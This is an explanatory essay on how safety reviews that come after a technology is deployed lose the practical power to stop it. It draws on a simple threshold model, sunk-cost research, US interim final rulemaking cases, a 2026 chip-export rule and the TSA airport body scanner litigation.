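# Safety review of AI systems after deployment, and how it can keep the power to stop them

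## What changes when a safety review comes after deployment

A safety review is an oversight body's formal judgement on whether a technology is safe enough to use. The body may be a court, a government agency, a company's board or an expert committee. Some reviews finish before deployment, the point at which a system begins to work on real people, customers or tasks. A drug regulator, for example, reads trial results before a medicine goes on sale. Other reviews take place while the system is already running. The experts and the law they apply may be the same in both cases. Does the date of the review change what they can decide?

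Reviews sometimes come after a system has been built, installed or released. US officials invited public comment on airport body scanners after installing them, utilities built nuclear reactors before they held licences to run them, and the US government reviewed the AI model Claude Fable 5 after its release. Such late reviews often lead to changes in a system but seldom to its removal.

### Four powers

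An oversight body may hold any of four powers. It can advise, which leaves the decision with someone else. It can attach conditions, such as a speed limit, a warning label or a duty to report accidents. It can delay the system. And it can veto the system, which means stopping it, either by refusing it at the outset or by ordering its withdrawal.

Advice and conditions still work fairly well after deployment, but delay has the opposite effect. A slow review keeps a new system out of use, but a deployed system keeps running during the review, so an oversight body that does nothing in effect approves it for the time being. To pause the system, the body has to issue an order, usually against an operator who will fight it.

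An agency can also have a legal veto that it cannot use in practice. Suppose a statute allows an agency to order a benefits computer switched off. If the agency does so, payments may stop, claimants may sue, legislators will call, and the agency will be blamed if the old clerical process works worse. An agency that cannot bear those consequences can in practice only attach conditions to the computer's use.

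David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its life, when they cannot foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, the technology is entrenched, and changing it takes a great deal of money and time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates this as a tension between knowledge and control. Harmful effects become evident only as firms put a technology into products, spread it and embed it in economic and social life, and those same steps make it hard to remove.

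Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that researchers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge's dilemma much more than they engage with his work. The usual statement of the dilemma also doesn't specify how much harder control becomes, or for which systems.

### Two thresholds

A small model makes the point more exact. The numbers are invented. Let B be the benefit that a system will bring, H the harm it will do if it turns out to be dangerous, and p the probability that it is dangerous. A reviewer who weighs these even-handedly refuses a new system when the expected harm exceeds the benefit:

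pH > B

Now suppose the system is already running. Taking it away has a withdrawal cost, C, which covers the future losses that removal itself causes. Leaving the system on is worth B − pH. Removing it is worth −C. The reviewer therefore withdraws it only when

pH > B + C

Suppose a system's benefit is B = 100, the harm if it is dangerous is H = 1,000, and the loss from withdrawing it once it is running is C = 150. The reviewer refuses a new system if p, the chance that it is dangerous, is above 100/1,000, or 10%, but withdraws a running one only if p is above (100 + 150)/1,000, or 25%. A system with a 15% chance of being dangerous has an expected harm of 150, so the reviewer would refuse it before deployment but leave it running afterward.

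The reviewer has the same values and evidence in both decisions and makes no mistake in either. The decisions differ only because the date of the review changes C. The probability of danger needed to justify withdrawing the system rises with C, from 50% at C = 400 to 100% at C = 900. At that point, the reviewer still has a veto but gains nothing by using it, even on a system that is certain to do the harm.

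C is easy to inflate. It includes refunds, dismantling, the disruption of going back to an older method, and the harm to people who have come to depend on the system, but not money the developer has already spent. If the system cost 500 to build, that 500 is gone whether or not the system runs tomorrow, so it appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

People count money already spent when deciding whether to continue a project, even when it should not affect the decision. In 1981 the US Senate debated whether to finish the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project that had already cost $1.1 billion. Senator Denton called termination "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) opens with that debate and then tests the reasoning on students. In one experiment, students imagined running an airline that had spent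 $10 million on a research project to build an aircraft invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper aircraft. Of 48 students, 41 voted to spend the last 10%. When other students read the same story with nothing yet spent, only 10 of 60 would invest $1 million.

In another version of the experiment, closer to the position of an outside reviewer, the students judged somebody else's company and had no part in its earlier decisions. Of those who read that the company had already spent the money, 37 of 58 still favoured finishing the aircraft, against 2 of 37 when it had spent nothing. Having no part in the earlier decisions weakened the effect, but most of it remained. Students who read of the earlier investment also put the aircraft's chance of commercial success higher, at 41 out of 100 against 34 for the others. A reviewer with the same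 bias would wrongly add past spending to C and also judge the system more favourably than the evidence allows.

The best-known experiment on this behaviour is Barry Staw's, from 1976. Business students played an executive at a declining company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others read that someone else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results and divided a further $20 million between the divisions. When the chosen division had done badly, the students who had chosen it gave it far more than the others did, a pattern Staw called escalating commitment.

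The escalation finding has not held up well, which weakens the case against having the agency that approved a system review it later. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated the original design with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants gave more to whichever division was succeeding, and personal responsibility made no difference. However, the replication left out a step in which students justified their first choice in writing, and that step may matter. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. Escalation is therefore a plausible reason for late reviewers to hesitate, but a weaker one than its reputation suggests. The threshold model does not depend on escalation, since a perfectly rational reviewer also faces the higher bar.

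### Who defends a running system

Developers can raise C, and some plan to. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted new plants under construction before opponents noticed them, so that by the time anyone challenged the licence there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Much of that represents money already spent, which should not affect the decision, but the executive expected that it would.

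Customers protect a product from withdrawal more strongly than completed construction does, because withdrawing it would cause them real losses in the future. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title phrase for building a company around an activity that the law does not clearly allow, and planning from the start to get the law changed. They describe companies that start in a legal grey area, grow "too big to ban", and then call on their users for political support. In the model, this growth raises C before a regulator has made any decision.

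Barry and Pollman's main example is Uber, the ride-hailing company. In 2015 the mayor of New York, Bill de Blasio, proposed to cap its growth. According to the 2016 draft of their article, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed passengers a 25-minute wait under the mayor's plan and led them to a petition. Uber also offered free rides to a protest at City Hall. The city received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. The proposal was not a safety review, but an agency that tried to withdraw a popular service on safety grounds would face similar opposition from its users.

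*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) looked at the whole US ride-hailing industry. Between 2009 and 2019, 64 cities enacted 130 local bans on ride-hailing. The companies sought state laws that would override local rules, using lobbyists and messages to their own users. From 2012 to 2019, states where the companies mobilised users were more likely to legalise ride-hailing, and also more likely to impose strict rules to protect passengers. Strictness rose only where users could write their own messages to lawmakers, which suggests that some users asked for things the companies had not intended.

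The result fits the four powers closely. Mobilised users made it harder for government to stop the service but easier to attach conditions to it. Passengers wanted the cars to be safer as well as to keep running, so the description of users as a company's shield is only partly right.

Managers also defend products already on sale. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, J. Scott Armstrong reports a role-playing exercise in which groups acted as managers of a company with a dangerous drug on the market. None of the 57 control groups would withdraw the drug, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. In a questionnaire describing that decision, 97% of respondents called it irresponsible. Armstrong varied how the players understood their role but not whether the drug was already on sale, so the exercise cannot show how much timing contributed to the resistance. It suggests that a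 reviewer should not wait for the operator to withdraw a system voluntarily.

### Who has to prove the case

Before deployment, the developer usually has to show that a system is safe enough, but afterwards someone else usually has to show that it is not. This shift matters most when the evidence is thin. If reasonable estimates of p in the model run from 5% to 30%, a developer cannot prove that the risk is below 10%, and a reviewer cannot prove that it is above 25%. A new system therefore stays off and a running one stays on, because each keeps its current status until someone meets the burden of proof.

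US courts add another burden. *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a First Circuit federal appeals decision about a port in Maine, sets out four questions for a judge deciding whether to halt a project during a lawsuit: whether the challenger will suffer irreparable harm without the halt, which side would suffer more from the wrong order, whether the challenger is likely to win in the end, and whether a halt would damage the public interest. The project's opponents have to address all four questions before a court has ruled on whether the project was lawful, while work on it continues.

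The same case contains the clearest judicial account of why officials rarely reverse themselves. Maine wanted to build a six-berth cargo terminal on Sears Island, which is uninhabited and covers 940 acres. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before deciding on it. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the study was inadequate, exaggerated the need for six berths and neglected the option of expanding an existing port on the mainland. The trial judge declined to halt the work, reasoning that no harm was irreparable because Maine could always remove the causeway to the island later.

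Judge Stephen Breyer, writing for the appeals court, replied that a causeway may stay in place even if it can physically be removed. As a project advances, agencies, suppliers, workers, neighbourhoods and local officials grow more attached to it and less willing to spend the time and money needed to change course. New businesses on the island might form "a new, vocal interest group" opposed to any return to the mainland site. Breyer also noted that building the causeway and then removing it would mean destroying and reseeding the clam beds twice, a withdrawal cost that does belong in C.

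Under NEPA, a judge can order an agency to produce a proper study and consider it, but cannot order the agency to choose differently. The further construction has gone, the more likely it is that asking officials to read a new document will be "an exercise in futility". Breyer contrasted NEPA with a statute that protects land on which Alaskan villagers hunt and fish. That statute limits the result as well as the procedure, so a court can compel the agency to alter a project that takes too much land, even one well under way. A reviewer with a legal standard for the outcome therefore loses less power when the review comes late than one who can only demand reconsideration.

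The appeals court sent the question of halting the terminal back to the trial judge to reconsider with these risks in mind, and added that the balance of harms might still favour going ahead. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), the trial court granted the halt on 30 May 1989, two months after the appeal. The challengers had gone to court while the project was still at an early stage.

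Breyer was describing what judges see of how agencies work, and he offered no measurements. Experiments support a milder version of his claim. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four decision problems from a 1988 study of people's preference for an option they have already chosen. They ran two experiments, each with a little over 300 US participants, and found strong support for the preference in three of the four problems. The participants were survey website users rather than officials with budgets and reputations at stake, but it is hard to see why such stakes would make officials more willing to reverse a decision.

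### What a late review can learn

Despite these drawbacks, late review can draw on evidence from use that no test can produce. For example, reports that ride-hailing passengers had been harassed, assaulted and robbed led to demands for passenger-protection rules. A reviewer who examined the app before its launch would have had no such reports.

A review after deployment can have a higher bar for stopping a system and still make better decisions, because it has better evidence. Suppose that the 15% risk in the model reflects ignorance, and that a year of use would show the true figure to be either 2% or 40%. A reviewer before deployment has to refuse the system, because 15% is above the 10% bar, and about two times in three the true risk will have been only 2%. A reviewer a year later keeps the system if the risk is 2% and withdraws it if the risk is 40%, which is above even the 25% bar for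 withdrawal. Apart from harm done during the year itself, late review goes wrong only for systems whose risk turns out to be between 10% and 25%. C determines the width of that range, and the loss from late review depends on how many systems fall within it. If C is 10 instead of 150, the bar for withdrawal is 11%, and late review loses almost nothing. C may well be that low for an online service with few users and a ready substitute.

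In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied the choice between deploying and learning from the results, or waiting and learning first. They showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the option open has a value of its own. A decision-maker who simply averages over the possible outcomes will miss that value and commit too soon.

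In a two-year example, a system brings a benefit of 50 each year. There is an 8% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it does harm of 1,000 in the second year if it is still running. By the start of the second year, everyone will know whether it is dangerous. The total benefit (B) is 100 and the expected harm (pH) is 80, so the simple rule of blocking a system when pH > B would allow this one.

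| Decision in year one | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy, with no way of withdrawing | 50 + 50 − 80 | 20 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 92% of 50 | 46 |
| Deploy, then withdraw at no cost if dangerous | 50 + 92% of 50 | 96 |
| Deploy, then withdraw at a cost of 150 if dangerous | 50 + 46 − 12 | 84 |

A reviewer who forgets that evidence is coming will value waiting at zero, because on the original 8% estimate a second-year launch would bring a benefit of 50 and a loss of 80, and so would never happen. That reviewer will prefer to deploy now, which is worth 20. A reviewer who remembers the evidence will see that waiting is worth 46, all of it from keeping the option open, and will hold off.

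The last two rows show why late review has serious defenders. If the system can be withdrawn, early use is worth much more than waiting, even at a withdrawal cost (C) of 150. Once C passes 625, early use is worth less than the 46 from waiting. Above 950, nobody would withdraw the system even on learning that it was dangerous, because withdrawal would cost more than the net loss of 950 from leaving it on, and the first row applies again.

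This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that evidence will arrive whether or not anyone uses the system, perhaps from laboratory tests or from another country. If evidence can come only from use, nobody learns anything by waiting, so waiting is worth zero and even an irreversible launch, worth 20, is better. The second is that the harm doesn't occur until the second year. If it occurs in the first, withdrawing the system comes too late to prevent any of it, and early use is again worth 20, less than half the value of waiting.

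## US agency rules that take effect before the public comments

Using a system early is worthwhile only if somebody will correct or withdraw it when the evidence turns out badly. US government agencies rely on such correction whenever they put a regulation into force before inviting comments on it. Regulations, or rules, bind people much as statutes do, and agencies often use them to introduce new programmes or technologies. Members of the public who comment on a rule can only advise, while a court can veto it by striking it down. Both powers weaken once the rule is in effect, and agencies often decide for themselves whether review comes before or after that point.

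### The ordinary order and the exceptions

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), passed in 1946, sets out the ordinary rulemaking procedure, known as notice and comment. The agency publishes a notice with either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Anyone may then comment. After reading the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, which must answer the significant objections. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later. The process can take months or years, and if the agency never answers the comments, the proposed rule does not take effect.

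Section 553 exempts some subjects from notice and comment, including military and foreign affairs, grants and benefits, and an agency's internal procedure. An agency may also skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, gives an example of each ground. The Department of Education found prior comment impracticable for a rule on education grants because a statute had set the starting date too soon. The Environmental Protection Agency found it unnecessary for a rule correcting some office addresses. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Department of the Interior found that delaying new safety measures for offshore drilling would be contrary to the public interest.

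An agency that skips prior comment can still ask for comments later, usually by issuing an interim final rule. The agency publishes the rule with its reason for not asking first, the rule takes effect, usually at once, and the public then has a period to comment. The agency may later issue a final rule that answers the comments and changes the text, but no general law requires it to. If it does nothing, the interim rule stays in force, whereas a proposed rule under the ordinary procedure doesn't take effect unless the agency acts.

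Agencies can also save time with a "direct final rule", which still lets the public stop a rule before it takes effect. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026), a paper from Harvard's environmental law programme, describes the process. The agency publishes a rule that it expects no one to oppose and sets a later date for it to take effect. If an adverse comment arrives before that date, the agency withdraws the rule and starts again with ordinary notice and comment. A single objector can therefore force a full review, whereas someone who objects to an interim final rule can only hope for a reply.

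### How often agencies ask afterwards

GAO examined 1,338 final rules that 52 agencies issued from 2003 to 2010. From these, it estimated that agencies gave no prior notice for 35% of the 568 major rules, plus or minus about seven percentage points, and for 44% of about 30,000 other rules. Major rules are broadly those with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more.

GAO then looked more closely at 123 major rules without prior notice, which it had found among the 367 major rules it checked. Those 367 included all 340 from 2007 to 2010 but only 27 from the four years before. The count is lower than 35% of all 568 major rules, which would be about 199, because GAO had not checked every rule. GAO warned against projecting its findings on the 123 onto the rest.

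| Major rules without prior notice that GAO read closely | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 123 |
| Agency had some discretion and asked for comments afterwards | 77 |
| Agency then issued a follow-up rule by June 2012 | 51 |
| Follow-up rule changed the text | 31 |

Agencies made most of the 31 changes in response to comments. In September 2009, for example, the Department of Homeland Security issued an interim rule on screening air cargo. Nearly two years later it finalised the rule and dropped two requirements that commenters had objected to, which made the rule cheaper to follow. The original requirements had been in force until then.

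In the other 26 cases the agencies published no response, although the public had commented on at least 15 of the rules. One of these rules defined a "pre-existing condition" under the 2010 health insurance reform and drew 4,627 comments. Officials told GAO that about 4,100 of them concerned a single aspect of the rule and that the comments had informed later guidance. The comments may well have informed that guidance, but nobody outside the agency could check whether they had.

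Agencies changed 61% of the rules they revisited, but 40% of all the rules on which they had asked for comments. The 40% figure is the better guide to a commenter's chances, because agencies may revisit mainly the rules they already want to change. Some of the 26 rules counted as unanswered may have received an answer after GAO stopped counting.

Agencies often skipped advance comment for reasons other than avoiding public input. The agencies said that in 84 of the 123 cases, a statute required or allowed them to proceed without notice, dictated what the rule must contain, or set a deadline too short for comments. About 70% of the rules at least partly concerned paying out federal money, such as disaster assistance, where delay would have hurt the recipients. GAO did not judge whether the agencies' claims of good cause were valid.

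GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to answer comments they receive after issuing a major rule. The office replied that a general policy would bring little benefit. It has since agreed that agencies should respond where they have discretion, but it has not promised guidance, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

### Four answers from the courts

Suppose an agency claims good cause, issues an interim final rule, takes comments and then issues a final rule, but a court later decides that the agency had no good cause. The APA does not specify whether the late comments repair the mistake. Section 706 requires judges to take account of "prejudicial error", which means that they should not overturn a decision because of a mistake that made no difference. In *Open Minds and Harmless Errors*, Hickman and Thomson (2016) found that the federal appeals courts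 gave sharply different answers.

Some courts hold that taking comments late never makes up for failing to take them first. In 1978 EPA published a list of areas that failed its air quality standards, took comments afterwards, and six months later confirmed many but not all of its decisions. The Fifth Circuit rejected this procedure in 1979. The judges reasoned that an agency is more likely to consider alternatives before it has issued a rule, and that if late comment were enough, any agency could skip the first round and "republish the regulation before a reviewing court could act". This approach could harm people who had arranged their affairs around such rules. Hickman and Thomson calculate that about 13,400 rules lacked prior notice in GAO's period alone. Agencies would also have less reason to invite late comments if judges gave them no credit for it.

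Other courts hold that taking public comments late always repairs the mistake of not taking them earlier. When a company complained that the Treasury had issued a temporary tax regulation without notice, the Federal Circuit said the complaint no longer mattered because the Treasury had since issued the final version. This approach protects existing rules, but it also removes most of an agency's reason to seek comments before a rule takes effect.

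The appeals court for the District of Columbia, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, took a middle position. It presumed that an agency that seeks comments only after its rule takes effect has already made up its mind, but let the agency prove otherwise by changing the rule or answering the comments carefully. In 2011 it applied this test to the same tax regulation. The tax authority had received one comment and changed nothing, but its thorough reply persuaded the judges that it had kept an open mind. Hickman and Thomson object that judges cannot know what officials were thinking, and that an agency that knows the test can write a long reply without considering a change.

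The fourth answer is to ask whether the mistake harmed the person who is suing. A dispute over the registration of sex offenders shows how differently judges can answer that question about a single rule. (A few courts found a further compromise in the remedy, by declaring a rule unlawful but leaving it in force while the agency corrected it.)

### One rule before five courts

In 2006 Congress required people convicted of sex offences to register with the authorities and made failure to register a federal crime. It left the Attorney General to specify whether the requirement applied to people convicted before 2006. On 28 February 2007 the Attorney General issued an interim final rule applying it to all of them, with immediate effect. As good cause, the Attorney General said that the government had to remove uncertainty and that delay would endanger the public.

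Three months later the Attorney General proposed broader guidelines on registration, this time with a comment period. They treated earlier offenders the same way, as did the final version, which took effect on 1 August 2008. Meanwhile prosecutors had charged people with failing to register under the interim rule. Several of those convicted appealed, arguing that no valid rule had applied to them at the time.

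Five circuits rejected the claim of good cause and then asked whether the mistake was harmless. In *United States v. Johnson* (2011), the Fifth Circuit decided that it was. The interim rule had already dealt with every argument Johnson raised in court, and the Attorney General had faced a yes-or-no question. The later comments had not changed the answer, and Johnson had not submitted one when he had the chance.

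The Third, Sixth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits disagreed. The Attorney General had options between covering all earlier offenders and covering none, such as leaving out people who had long since completed their sentences. The Third Circuit found that commenters on the guidelines had proposed alternatives of this kind, which the interim rule never mentioned. It didn't matter whether Johnson himself would have commented, because public defenders and campaign groups would almost certainly have done so for people in his position.

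The courts drew opposite conclusions from the fact that the rule stayed the same. The Fifth Circuit took it to show that earlier comments would have made no difference. The Third Circuit saw it as part of a pattern, because the Attorney General had issued the interim rule right after losing the same argument in court, saying that its purpose was to shut off such claims. An unchanged rule is poor evidence for either view, because it could mean that the rule was right from the start or that the agency ignored the comments, and a judge reviewing it years later can seldom tell which.

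Hickman and Thomson wanted courts to presume that rules put into effect before public comment were invalid unless the agency proved otherwise, partly by showing how it had responded to comments and why it had not sought them earlier. Four years later, the Supreme Court took the opposite approach.

### *Little Sisters of the Poor*

The case concerned the requirement that employers' health plans cover contraception. In 2017 three federal departments issued interim final rules that let many more employers opt out on religious or moral grounds. The departments took comments afterwards and issued final rules in 2018 that differed little from the interim ones. Pennsylvania and New Jersey sued, and the Third Circuit ruled against the departments, partly because it found they had not kept an open mind.

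In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to apply the open mind test because it found no such test in the text of the APA. It held that the departments had followed the required procedure, since the interim rules contained everything the APA requires in a proposed rule and the departments had taken comments and given reasons for the final rules. The interim rules served as the proposal even though they had been binding law from the day they were published.

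The Court did not decide whether the departments had good cause to skip prior comment. An interim rule still needs a valid exception, and a person punished under one, like the unregistered offenders, can still argue that it had none. Before the 2020 decision, an agency without good cause risked losing the final rule too, at least in some circuits. Afterward, the main risk was that a court would strike down the interim rule before the agency replaced it, and by then the rule would already have been in effect for months. The day after the decision, Kristin Hickman published a commentary, asking in its title whether the Court had gutted the APA's rulemaking procedures.

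The concern raised in that commentary depends on how much less attention agencies give to comments that arrive after a rule takes effect. If they gave early and late comments equal attention, the order would hardly matter.

### Is late comment weaker?

The usual argument is that officials become committed to a rule they have written, defended and begun to enforce, so they tend to treat objections as something to rebut. Hickman and Thomson point to a preference for the status quo and, citing the legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld's 2002 work, to confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already believes. A Treasury official told Hickman in conversation that the department put much more work into temporary regulations than into proposed ones, because the temporary ones were binding. That is only one anecdote, but the experiments on preference for an existing choice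 also support the argument.

A related argument is that people who expect to be ignored will not comment, so the agency will learn less. GAO's figures are evidence against this, at least for major rules, since agencies reported receiving comments on 48 of the 51 that they followed up. The comments may still have been fewer or less careful than they would have been a year earlier. Businesses that had already spent money complying, for instance, had less reason to press for a cheaper alternative.

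Others doubt that taking comments before a rule takes effect works much better. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of EPA, argued in 1992 that notice and comment is a staged performance, because an agency has usually settled the important questions in informal talks with interested parties before it publishes a proposal. In his view, the comments mainly build a record for the courts. The political scientist William West found in 2004 that public comments seldom changed a rule much, because officials had made the main choices while drafting it. Stephanie Stern, whose 2002 article Hickman and Thomson cite, thinks that merely publishing a proposal commits officials to it prematurely.

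If these writers are right, the courts compare late comment with an ideal that agencies seldom meet, and taking comments after a rule takes effect does less harm than judges suppose. But Hickman and Thomson note that Stern's reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion, because if a proposal alone fixes officials' minds, a binding rule should fix them more firmly. Nobody has measured the difference directly. GAO counted how often agencies changed rules after late comments but had no comparison group of rules with early comments. Agencies also choose which rules take effect before comment, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

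The difference in what happens when an agency does nothing is easier to establish, since it doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. GAO looked at 120 interim rules, 56 of them major. By June 2012 agencies had finalised 29 of the major rules and 37 of the other 64. The finalised rules took 452 days on average, and the slowest took more than six years. Michael Asimow, a law professor who published the standard study of interim final rules in 1999, had already gathered evidence that agencies often fail to finalise them. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite Dan Bosch of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, who reported in 2020 that agencies had never finalised about 60% of the interim rules published since the early 1990s.

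Some of those rules were surely harmless, and an agency may leave a rule alone because nobody objects to it. But agencies also have a reason to neglect comments that arrive after a rule takes effect, even if their staff are fair-minded. Overworked officials have to answer the comments on a proposed rule before they can put it into effect. Once an interim rule is in effect, answering comments can only bring them more work or a weaker rule.

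Asimow still did not want agencies to stop using interim rules. He objected to those issued without a valid exception, which he considered plainly invalid. When an agency has good cause to skip prior comment, the public can usually comment late or not at all. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has therefore urged agencies since 1995 to invite late comments in such cases and publish a reply.

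### Skipped comment in 2025 and 2026

Hart-Curran and Kranz describe several new ways the second Trump administration has used the exceptions. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services ended its policy, in place since 1971, of inviting comments on rules about grants and benefits, which the APA exempts from comment. In December the Department of Justice removed civil rights regulations against practices that discriminate in effect but not by intent. It took no comments before or after, on the ground that the regulations concerned recipients of federal grants. The White House also told agencies to repeal, without notice, any rules they judged unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, but few agencies had done so by the summer of 2026.

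The share of rules issued without prior comment is not obviously unusual. Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that agencies issued about 31% of final rules without notice and comment between 20 January and 31 July 2025. That is below either of GAO's estimates for 2003 to 2010, though the two counts may differ in method. The agencies' choice of which rules to issue this way is more unusual. EPA, for example, gave prior notice for all 30 major rules it issued between 2003 and 2010, but in July 2025 it used interim final rules to postpone pollution limits for two industries.

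One of these rules gave oil and gas producers more time to meet standards for methane and other emissions. EPA argued that comment was unnecessary because it was changing only a few deadlines. Environmental groups asked a court to strike the rule down, arguing that a delay that affected public health was not a trivial change. In December EPA answered the comments it had received and issued a final rule. The court then dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot, without ruling on whether EPA had good cause.

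The other rule postponed limits on toxic emissions from iron and steel plants. The judges in this case heard the challenges to the interim and final rules together, and in July 2026 they also dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot. They wrote that even if EPA had lacked good cause, "we could provide no meaningful relief", because the agency had since taken comments and issued the final rule. The interim rule had taken effect a year earlier. The Fifth Circuit had warned of this in 1979. The groups could still challenge the final rules, but no judgement could change the fact that the plants had already operated for months under the looser deadlines.

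A court can still stop an interim rule if it acts before a final rule replaces the interim one. In February 2026 the Department of Justice issued an interim rule changing how its immigration appeals board works, so that many people facing deportation would lose their appeals as a matter of course. To skip prior comment, it relied on the exceptions for internal procedure and foreign affairs. Within about three months a federal district court had rejected both arguments and struck down the parts of the rule that needed prior comment. The government has appealed. The statute was the same as in the EPA cases, but here no final rule had yet replaced the interim one.

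Taking public comments after a rule takes effect can protect a restriction as well as a relaxation. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive technology, filed an interim final rule on remote access to computing power. US law had long restricted the shipment of advanced AI chips to China. But since 2009 the bureau had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company could use chips in a data centre in a third country. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way.

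Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of chip power, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many US-owned customers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Some of the rule's changes surprised the industry.

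The case for issuing the rule before taking comments is stronger here than for the EPA deadlines. If the bureau had published a proposal and waited a year, customers could have spent it buying chips and signing contracts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export controls from section 553, so the bureau did not have to invite comments. The exemption also leaves a company with little basis to sue if the bureau doesn't answer its comments.

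The rule took effect on 19 November, and the 60-day comment period ends on about 18 January 2027. Some companies have 90 days to comply with parts of the rule, so they will have to plan for requirements while still arguing against them. If the bureau takes as long as the agencies in GAO's sample, a final rule will appear in early 2028. By then data centre operators will have chosen sites, suppliers and customers to fit the interim version, and some will have reason to defend it.

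## Airport body scanners: public comment ordered after the machines were installed

Unlike most agencies that issue interim final rules, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, didn't invite public comments even after it had made body scanners its main screening method. In 2011 a court held that TSA should have taken comments first and ordered it to do so, but let it keep using the scanners in the meantime. TSA published its response to the comments in 2016, nine years after the first scanners reached its checkpoints.

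### From six airports to seventy-eight

A metal detector cannot find a ceramic knife or a packet of explosive powder. In 2004 Congress told TSA to give high priority to equipment that could, and TSA bought two kinds of scanner. One bounced millimetre waves, a form of radio energy, off the body, and the other, the backscatter scanner, used weak X-rays. Both produced a crude picture of the passenger without clothes, which an officer in a separate room checked for hidden objects.

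From 2007 TSA used the scanners as a second check on selected passengers who had already walked through a metal detector. In 2009 it began trying them as the first check, or primary screening, at a few airports. In May of that year more than 30 organisations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked the government to hold a 90-day public rulemaking and to suspend primary screening by scanner in the meantime. TSA responded to their concerns about the scanners but ignored the request for a rulemaking. At the end of 2009 it had about 40 scanners at 19 airports, and six of those airports used them for primary screening.

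On 25 December 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an aircraft over the United States with a non-metallic bomb hidden in his underwear. Early in 2010 TSA decided to use scanners for primary screening everywhere. TSA's final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), describes the 2009 trials of primary screening as a response to the bombing attempt. But the organisations had objected to primary screening seven months before the attempt, so the attempt can explain the rapid expansion but not the original plan.

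EPIC and its allies petitioned again in April 2010. TSA replied that it did not have to hold a rulemaking each time it improved its screening. In July EPIC sued and asked for an emergency halt, which the court refused on 1 September. By the end of the year TSA was running 486 scanners at 78 airports and planned to add 500 more during 2011. More than 90% of the 486 had arrived after the first request for public comment.

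### The 2011 decision

The case, usually called *EPIC v. DHS*, went to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, or D.C. Circuit. TSA argued that its decision fell under three exceptions to notice and comment. Judge Ginsburg rejected all three in *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al* (2011).

TSA called the change a matter of internal procedure, since passengers already had to pass through a checkpoint. Ginsburg replied that a picture of the unclothed body intrudes on privacy in a way that a metal detector doesn't, and that "few if any regulatory procedures" affect so many people so directly. TSA also said it was only interpreting existing law. But Congress had never specifically required body scanners, and on TSA's reasoning an agency could write a broad regulation and then "interpret" it to impose almost anything. TSA also described the decision as a general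 policy that bound nobody, because some airports had no scanners and TSA could stop using them at the others. Ginsburg found this absurd, since passengers have to follow whatever procedure their airport uses on the day they fly.

TSA had not claimed good cause, the exception that best fits an emergency. It asked the judges to confirm that it could still do so later, but they declined to say. With an interim final rule in early 2010, TSA could have installed the scanners at once and taken comments the same year, provided a court accepted the bombing attempt as good cause.

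The court rejected EPIC's other claims, including that the scans violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. It held that the need to find explosives outweighed the intrusion. It noted that TSA obscured and deleted the images, but gave more weight to passengers' freedom to choose a pat-down instead.

The programme was lawful in substance, but TSA had adopted it unlawfully. The court ordered TSA to hold the rulemaking "promptly" but set no date. It left the scanners running because striking down the rule "would severely disrupt an essential security operation".

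### Remand without vacatur

Lawyers call this remedy remand without vacatur because the court sends a rule back for correction without striking it down. The usual test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1993 decision of the same court about fees charged to nuclear businesses. Judges consider how serious the agency's mistake was, and therefore how doubtful it is that the agency chose correctly. They also consider how disruptive it would be to strike down a rule that the agency may soon restore.

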